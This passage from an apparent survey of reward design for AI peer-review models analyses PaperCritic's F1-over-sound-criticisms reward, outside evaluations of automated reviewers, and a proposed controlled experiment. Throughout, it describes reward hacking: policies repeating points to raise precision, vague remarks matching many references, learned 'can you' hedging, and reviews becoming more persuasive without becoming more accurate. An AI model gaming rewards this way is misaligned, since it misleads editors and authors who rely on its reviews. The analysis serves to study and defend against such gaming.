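They then switched to F1, combined with a learned reward model, and trained for longer. The model began to repeat identical critiques, write excessively long outputs and pick the better answer less often. To counter this, they instructed the model that computes similarity to check first for repeated arguments. These critiques weren't paper reviews, so the result shows only that such a reward can fail this way.

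PaperCritic's formula has the same loophole. Suppose a review has two good points and two bad ones, and the good points match two of six references. Precision is 0.50, recall is 0.33 and F1 is 0.40. If the policy writes each good point three times, six of its eight points are good. Precision rises to 0.75 and F1 to 0.46, although the review makes no new points. Repetition isn't the best strategy, since deleting the bad points instead would raise F1 to 0.50.

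Ryu and colleagues don't report whether PaperCritic repeats criticisms, and their scoring doesn't remove duplicates. *Eat Your Precision* (2026), which proposes a similar F1 reward for rubric-based training in general, judges precision by factual correctness and necessity. A necessity check could catch a repeated point that a soundness check would accept.

### One remark that matches many

Recall also depends on what counts as a match. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) compared human reviews with reviews from general models not specially trained to review papers. For one paper, the study's matcher paired a single broad statement of praise by Llama 4 with six separate human remarks.

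If such matches counted towards a reward, vague statements would score highly. With ten human remarks as references, one vague statement that matched six would have a recall of 0.60 and, if it were true, an F1 of 0.75. A precise statement that matched one would have an F1 of 0.18.

Fichtl and colleagues found that this problem was much smaller for weaknesses, so they left strengths out of their main comparison. PaperCritic writes only criticisms, and its matcher accepts a pair only if the generated point makes essentially the same criticism as the reference and is at least as specific. So "The experiments are insufficient" should not match a reference about unequal training data.

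One point can still match several references, which could reward combining several specific objections into a single point. The soundness rule makes this risky, because one false premise makes the whole point unsound. PaperCritic's points grew from about 94 to 156 tokens each during reinforcement learning, but the extra length could be either useful detail or combined objections.

### Dependence on the soundness scorer

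GPT-5.4 labelled the data and scored the final tests, but smaller models gave the rewards during training. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B judged substantiveness and matched points with references. It was much worse at judging soundness, where its scores correlated with GPT-5.4's at only 0.24.

Ryu and colleagues therefore distilled GPT-5.4's soundness judgements into a 4-billion-parameter model by fine-tuning it on about 16,300 examples to reproduce GPT-5.4's scores and explanations. They planned for 45% of the examples to be points from the dataset and 55% to be points written by two earlier versions of the policy, so the scorer trained on the kind of text it would later judge.

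Distillation raised the small model's correlation with GPT-5.4 from −0.06 to 0.41 on papers held out from its training. To see how much this mattered, Ryu and colleagues trained the policy again with the undistilled model as the soundness scorer.

| Soundness scorer | Correlation with GPT-5.4 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen3-4B | 0.41 | 47.4 | 51.4 | 45.1 |
| Undistilled Qwen3-4B | −0.06 | 20.4 | 33.6 | 19.7 |

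The F1 of 19.7 is barely better than the 17.6 achieved without a soundness check, so most of PaperCritic's gain from the check depends on a scorer that can tell true premises from false ones. However, the undistilled scorer's judgements were essentially unrelated to GPT-5.4's, so the test compares a moderately good scorer with a useless one. It doesn't show how much F1 would fall with a slightly worse scorer or rise with a better one.

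A correlation of 0.41 still leaves many errors for a policy to exploit. Soundness is also hard to judge without a reference. Gemini-2.5-pro judged the correctness of 49 critiques from Wang and colleagues' data with 73% accuracy on its own, and with 92% when it compared each critique's core arguments with a human's. Wang and colleagues also found that a reward model trained only once became less accurate as the policy changed, while one they kept updating stayed accurate. Ryu and colleagues trained their scorer before reinforcement learning began and describe no later updates.

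### Results and human checks

Ryu and colleagues built PaperCritic from Qwen3-4B, a general model. They fine-tuned it on the reference points, then trained it with GRPO, using six reviews per paper. They tested it on 100 ICLR papers from the same dataset.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 11.3 | 29.6 | 11.2 |
| After fine-tuning | 23.0 | 25.6 | 16.6 |
| PaperCritic-4B | 47.4 | 51.4 | 45.1 |
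| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.0 | 55.2 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3 | 73.8 | 39.1 |

PaperCritic's lead comes from precision, as Claude Opus 5 covered far more of the references. PaperCritic's margin over DeepSeek-V4-Flash has a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 12.6 points, so the two may be equally good, which would still be impressive for PaperCritic, a model with 4 billion parameters.

Ryu and colleagues also trained the same base model with other methods, including a preference reward like ReviewRL's and a reward for textual similarity to the reference points. None of these exceeded an F1 of 23.7. The comparison favours PaperCritic because its training reward was nearly the same as the test measure. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the grader, PaperCritic's F1 was 44.4, compared with 33.3 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so its lead doesn't depend on GPT-5.4's grading alone. But recall was still measured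 against reference points mostly written by GPT-5.2 and selected by GPT-5.4.

The improvement carried over to other sciences. On 50 papers from Nature-family journals, F1 rose from 26.8 after fine-tuning to 58.7 after reinforcement learning, again with GPT-5.4 as the grader.

The human evidence is much more limited. Seven experts each compared PaperCritic's review of one paper with DeepSeek-V4-Flash's, and five preferred PaperCritic's. If the systems were equally good, a result at least this favourable would occur about 23% of the time. The experts also picked the five best points from each pair of reviews, and 19 of the 35 came from PaperCritic. Random picks would have given PaperCritic about 18 if both systems wrote their usual number of points. Ryu and colleagues call these results preliminary.

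### "Can you" and other habits

After reinforcement learning, 72% of PaperCritic's points contained the words "can you", up from almost none. The share containing "But it is unclear that" rose from 0.3% to 42%. Points with either phrase were more often sound than points without it.

The definition of soundness probably explains this. A criticism that the paper lacks some piece of evidence has a true premise as long as the evidence is missing. No paper includes every possible experiment, so asking for a missing one is safer than asserting that a result is wrong. GPT-5.4 is instructed that polite wording doesn't rescue a false premise, and the substantiveness check should reject trivial requests. Some of these questions are excellent criticisms, such as whether the examples that a method constructs really lie where the paper's explanation requires them to. But the reward still favors a cautious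 request over a bold objection, even when the objection would be correct.

It is harder to explain why complaints about inconsistent notation rose from 0.3% to 9.5% of points, since they were sound 25 percentage points less often than the other points. One was a request to replace an equation with an identical one. The small scorer may have missed such errors during training. The complaints may also have been reinforced because they appeared in reviews that were good overall, since GRPO gives every point in a review the same advantage.

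### One point at a time

The variant with separate rewards addresses this problem. The policy receives the paper and the points it has written so far, then either adds one point or stops. GRPO compares several possible next steps for the same input. A false point therefore gets a low reward even if the rest of the review is excellent.

| Next step | Reward |
|---|---|
| Sound and substantive, matches a new reference | +1 |
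| Sound and substantive, matches no reference | +0.1 |
| Sound but not substantive | −0.25 |
| Unsound, or repeats an earlier point | −1 |
| Stops after covering all references | +1 |
| Stops after covering a share $c$ of them | $-0.5(1-c)$ |

This reward directly penalises repetition, which the F1 reward does not. It also gives the policy an incentive to stop. Suppose the next point will match a new reference with probability $p$ and will otherwise be unsound. Its expected reward is $2p - 1$, which is better than stopping if $p > (1+c)/4$, where $c$ is the fraction of references already covered. This threshold rises from 25% at the start to 37.5% when half of the references are covered, and to almost 50% near full coverage. After full coverage, any further point lowers the reward by 0.25. The policy has no access to the references, so it has to learn to estimate when to stop from the paper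 and its own earlier points.

Despite these advantages, the variant reached an F1 of only 37.1, compared with 45.1 for the whole-review reward. Ryu and colleagues conclude that one F1 score per review gives the policy enough detail to learn from. Scorer errors may also explain the gap, because a single wrong verdict can turn a point's reward from +1 to −1 but changes the precision of an eight-point review by only an eighth. Another possible reason is that the point rewards are hand-picked and don't add up to F1, the measure used in the test.

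### Reviews A and B, and criticisms nobody had raised

Suppose the invented paper has three reference points, one of which is the unequal training data. Review A's generic remarks may be true, but they don't threaten a main claim and are too vague to match a reference point, so its precision, recall and reward are all 0. Review B's single point is sound and substantive and matches one reference point, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.33 and its reward is 0.50. The ratings don't affect either reward. The easiest way to raise Review A's reward would be to turn a generic remark into a request for specific evidence that a main claim needs and the paper lacks. This change would often make the review better too.

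Suppose that neither the human reviewers nor GPT-5.2 had noticed the unequal training data. Review B's precision would still be 1, but its recall and reward would both be 0.

In a longer review, a new discovery earns something, though much less than a known problem. Take a review with four points, two of them good, that covers two of five references. Its F1 is 0.44, and a fifth point changes it as follows:

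| Added point | F1 |
|---|---|
| True and important, already among the references | 0.60 |
| True and important, but new | 0.48 |
| False | 0.40 |

If precision were also based on matching, the new discovery would lower the reward to 0.40, just as the false point does. The separate soundness check prevents this, which may be one reason PaperCritic did much better than the version that counted unmatched points as errors.

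Valid criticisms outside the references are probably common. Fichtl and colleagues found that a single human reviewer raised only 27% of the weaknesses that the other reviewers of the same ICLR paper raised. For *Nature Communications*, the figure was 14%. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed human and AI reviews of Nature-family papers. One expert described a criticism by Claude 4.5 as a major issue that no human reviewer had pointed out.

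Adding GPT-5.2's points to the references helps with criticisms that people miss but GPT-5.2 finds. Reporting a flaw that both miss can raise only precision. In the point-by-point variant, the policy gets a tenth as much reward for reporting such a flaw as for reporting a known one. If it has already covered all the references, it gets a penalty of 0.25 for reporting the flaw and a reward of 1 for stopping.

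## What outside tests find in automated reviews

PaperCritic's developers tested it with nearly the same measure they had used as its reward, and most other developers also designed their own tests. Three studies by outside groups are more neutral. None of them tests a system trained to review with a reward, but they do test the kinds of model that reward training starts from.

### Scoring a review piece by piece

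*PRISM* (Phan, Huynh et al., 2026) compared human reviews with reviews from five systems on 600 papers from ICLR 2026, ICML 2025 and NeurIPS 2025. CycleReviewer, DeepReviewer and SEA-E were fine-tuned, and the study classes Reviewer2 and TreeReview as prompted systems. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a lightweight general model, split each review into small pieces and labelled them, and formulas turned the labels into scores on four dimensions.

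For depth, Gemini labels each statement as a claim or as a premise that supports one. A premise gets 0 if it is vague, 1 if it refers to the manuscript and 2 if it refers to other literature. If $R$ is the share of statements that are premises and $S$ is the premises' average grade divided by 2, depth is

$$\frac{2RS}{R+S}$$

Suppose Review B, which found the flaw in the invented paper, reads "The comparison is unfair. Table 3 shows that the baseline had less training data." It has one claim and one premise with a grade of 1, so $R$, $S$ and the depth score are all 0.5, about the human average. If Table 3 showed the opposite, the depth score would be the same, because the grade depends on what a premise refers to, not on whether it is true.

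To score novelty, a program searches for earlier papers related to each remark about the paper's originality. Gemini then rates how well those papers support the remark, from −2 (they contradict it) to +2 (they fully support it). This method favours praise, because "the idea is new" counts as supported if the search finds nothing similar, while "the idea is not new" needs a specific earlier paper. SEA-E, which has the highest novelty score, called the work novel in 83% of such remarks, compared with 62% for human reviewers. DeepReviewer, which has the lowest score, did so least often (41%).

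The third dimension, flaws, has separate scores for coverage and order. Gemini discards criticisms it classifies as invalid, pools the rest from human and automated reviews, and labels each one critical or minor. A review's coverage is the share of the pool it contains, and a system that lists more flaws also adds more to the pool. Suppose a human finds three valid critical flaws and a system finds six, with one in common. The pool has eight, so the system covers 75% and the human 38%, even if the human found the three that matter most.

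The order score is highest when critical flaws come first, but it hardly penalises the wrong order. With one critical and one minor flaw, listing the minor one first still scores 0.86 out of 1.

For constructiveness, Gemini rates every comment from 0 to 2 on actionability, specificity, justification, proposed solution and tone.

| | Depth | Novelty | Critical flaws | Minor flaws | Order | Constructiveness |
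|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| CycleReviewer | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| DeepReviewer | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| Reviewer2 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| SEA-E | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| TreeReview | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

DeepReviewer leads in constructiveness partly because it scored higher on proposing solutions, averaging 0.78 out of 2 compared with 0.43 for human reviewers. Its training examples had been rewritten to include concrete suggestions, and this outside test indicates that it learned to make them through fine-tuning.

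Fifteen researchers checked Gemini's labels on 25 papers. They agreed with Gemini in 78.2% of cases on whether a flaw was valid, and Phan and colleagues report an F1 of 0.88 for the valid flaws. If both figures describe the same flaws, nearly all the agreement must have been on flaws that both Gemini and the researchers called valid. The check therefore provides almost no evidence that Gemini can recognise an invalid criticism.

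### Accepted and rejected papers

Phan and colleagues then compared each reviewer's scores on accepted and rejected papers. Human reviews scored 0.049 higher for critical flaws and 0.018 higher for minor flaws on rejected papers, and scored higher for novelty and order on accepted papers. Among the automated systems, the only significant difference was in DeepReviewer's order score, which was 0.011 higher on accepted papers. The researchers conclude that the systems apply much the same standard to papers regardless of merit.

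A review can score well on the separate dimensions and still hardly depend on the paper's merit, because depth and constructiveness describe how the comments are written. Suppose a reviewer of a sound paper asks for one more dataset, points to the relevant table and explains what the result would show. A reviewer of the invented paper reports the unequal training data, points to a table and explains how to retrain the baseline. Both reviews can get the same scores, although only the second describes a problem that could be grounds for rejection. A model that writes five well-supported requests for any paper would score well on both dimensions, but its reviews wouldn't help an editor decide which papers to reject.

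Coverage of flaws doesn't measure merit either. A reviewer who found every flaw in every paper would score 1 on accepted and rejected papers alike, and so would also appear insensitive to merit. The number of valid critical flaws per paper would be a better measure.

The systems' scores also vary more from paper to paper, which makes differences harder to detect. For critical flaws, the standard deviation is 0.16 for human reviews and about 0.3 for most of the systems. With 404 accepted and 196 rejected papers, the difference of 0.049 between the two groups in human reviews is about 3.6 standard errors. The same difference in a typical system would be about 1.9 standard errors, too small to be significant. The human reviews also had an advantage unrelated to judgement, because the venues used them to decide which papers to accept.

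A second study, *PRAIB* (Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues, 2026), counted the weaknesses listed in reviews of ICLR and NeurIPS papers. It tested four general models (GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5) and OpenReviewer, a small model fine-tuned on real reviews. For the 2025 papers, human reviewers listed an average of 5.24 weaknesses for accepted papers and 5.93 for rejected ones. The average rose by about as much for GPT-5, from 9.78 to 10.64, and for OpenReviewer, from 5.95 to 6.54. DeepSeek's count hardly changed, and Qwen listed slightly fewer weaknesses for rejected papers. These counts don't separate fatal flaws from trivial ones, but they suggest that not all automated reviewers are insensitive to merit.

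### How much of the human reviews the models cover

Żurawicki and colleagues also split the reviews of the 2025 papers into individual points and matched the generated points with the human ones. They used Gemma to judge the matches, although it was also one of the models tested.

| | Human weaknesses covered | Generated weaknesses with no match | Human strengths covered | Generated strengths with no match |
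|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93% | 24% | 94% | 15% |
| Qwen | 84% | 27% | 89% | 19% |
| Gemma | 77% | 32% | 90% | 26% |
| OpenReviewer | 73% | 32% | 78% | 23% |
| DeepSeek | 70% | 30% | 92% | 19% |
| Average | 79% | 29% | 89% | 20% |

The average coverage of 79% for weaknesses is suspiciously high compared with the 27% that Fichtl and colleagues measured between human reviewers of the same ICLR paper. The two studies used different methods, but much of the gap probably comes from lenient matching. Gemma had to match two points if they shared at least one substantive piece of information, so a complaint about missing baselines might match the remark about unequal training data. This is a version of the problem with broad statements described in the section on PaperCritic.

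Listing more points also helps coverage. GPT-5, which had the highest coverage, listed 10.2 weaknesses per paper, compared with 5.6 for the human reviewers. Żurawicki and colleagues suggest that strengths are better covered because every model listed more of them than the humans did.

The table measures agreement with human reviewers, not accuracy, because nobody checked the points against the papers. A weakness that no human reviewer raised may still be a real flaw, and the automated review may also repeat a human reviewer's error.

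### Ratings that start too high

In *Pre-review to Peer review*, Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025) asked nine general open-weight models that had not been adapted for reviewing to rate papers from a collection of 28,033. The test compared the models' ratings directly with human ratings, so it needed no judge.

The models' average ratings ranged from 7.56 to 8.98 out of 10, while most human ratings were between 3 and 7. Akella and colleagues describe this as inflation of 3 to 5 points. Their own error figures imply less inflation, because the models' ratings differed from the human ones by 2.1 to 3.4 points on average, and the average inflation can't exceed that difference.

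The models' stated confidence was also high, typically 8 to 9 out of 10, whether or not their ratings were accurate. Some gave higher confidence with the full paper than with only the abstract, but the full paper did not make them much more accurate, and it raised the average error of Llama-3.3-70B from 2.84 to 3.38.

The models' rating errors were largest on weak papers. They were off by about 4.5 to 6.2 points on papers that humans rated 3 or lower, compared with 0.6 to 1.0 points on papers rated 7 or higher. A program that rated every paper 8 would produce the same pattern, so the small errors on good papers are not evidence of skill.

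Reward training has to correct this starting tendency, but a policy that gives nearly every paper the same high rating provides little training signal for GRPO. DeepSeek gave 93% of papers an 8 under the shorter of Żurawicki and colleagues' two sets of instructions. If a policy started out like this, all eight ratings in a group would be 8 at least 56% of the time. A rating-match reward would then be the same for the whole group and provide no training signal.

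But much of the inflation disappears without any reward. Akella and colleagues added instructions on how to use the rating scale and let two of the models reason for longer. The average error fell from 1.88 to 1.13 for one and from 2.78 to 1.85 for the other, though the test doesn't show how much each change contributed. OpenReviewer's ratings were distributed almost like human ones after fine-tuning alone. Fine-tuning also did far more than the reward to bring ReviewRL's ratings closer to the human averages. A fair test of a rating-match reward should therefore start from a model whose ratings are no longer inflated. Otherwise, most of the improvement could come from the policy lowering every rating.

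One of the nine models, gpt-oss-120b, also predicted citations slightly better than the human reviewers did. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.21 with citations over five years, compared with 0.14 for human ratings. Training with a citation reward like ReviewGuard's may therefore start from a model that already predicts citations better than reviewers do. But part of this advantage, like ReviewGuard's, may come from memory.

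### A test that would separate the rewards

There is no known human evaluation of ReviewRL, REMOR or the 2026 systems by people outside the teams that built them. The closest substitute is a comparison in *ProReviewer*, which presents a competing system. Five experienced reviewers compared reviews of 50 papers without knowing which system had written them. They preferred ProReviewer's reviews to those of a reimplemented ReviewRL on actionability, grounding and technical depth, but the reimplementation did not use ReviewRL's original reward.

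*ProReviewer* also tests systems on 115 papers that each contain one deliberately inserted error. Its own system reported 27% of the errors and the reimplemented ReviewRL 17%, compared with 5% for DeepReviewer and 2% for CycleReviewer, both retrained on the same data. The rewards may have helped, but the systems also differ in how they produce a review.

A controlled comparison would change only the reward. Every policy would start from the same fine-tuned model and train on the same papers, with the same algorithm and number of steps. One policy would learn from each of these rewards:

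- closeness to the average human rating
- the venue's decision
- later citations
- REMOR's sentence and overlap scores
- a judge's comparison with a reference review
- rubrics written for known weaknesses
- PaperCritic's F1 over sound criticisms

The fine-tuned model with no further training would be the control. ActReview's rubrics would need adapting to whole reviews. Repeating each run with different random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance.

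Experts would then judge individual criticisms without knowing which policy wrote them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* offers a workable procedure, in which 45 scientists assessed papers in their own fields and judged each criticism's correctness, significance and evidence. Experts in this comparison would also judge specificity, such as whether the criticism would fit another paper on the same topic equally well. The set should include some comments copied from reviews of other papers. If the experts rate these as highly as the rest, they aren't checking the criticisms against the paper.

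Some papers should appear in two versions, one sound and one with an inserted flaw. In the sound version of the invented paper, the baseline would have as much training data as the proposed method. A good policy would object to the flawed version and rate it lower, without making the same objection to the sound one. This would measure how much reviews depend on a paper's merit without relying on a venue's decision.

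The experiment would be large but feasible. If 50% of the criticisms are true under one reward and 60% under another, detecting that difference with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power takes about 390 criticisms per reward, or roughly 50 reviews with eight criticisms each. Testing seven rewards and the control would require about 3,100 expert judgements, and somewhat more because errors in the same review tend to be related.

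The results should include the number of true, specific criticisms per review as well as the share of criticisms that are false, because a policy could keep that share low by making only one safe criticism per review. A second group of experts could skim the paper and pick the better of two reviews. If they preferred reviews from the policy trained on a judge's verdicts, but the careful check found its criticisms no more accurate than the control's, the reward would have made its reviews more persuasive without making them more accurate.
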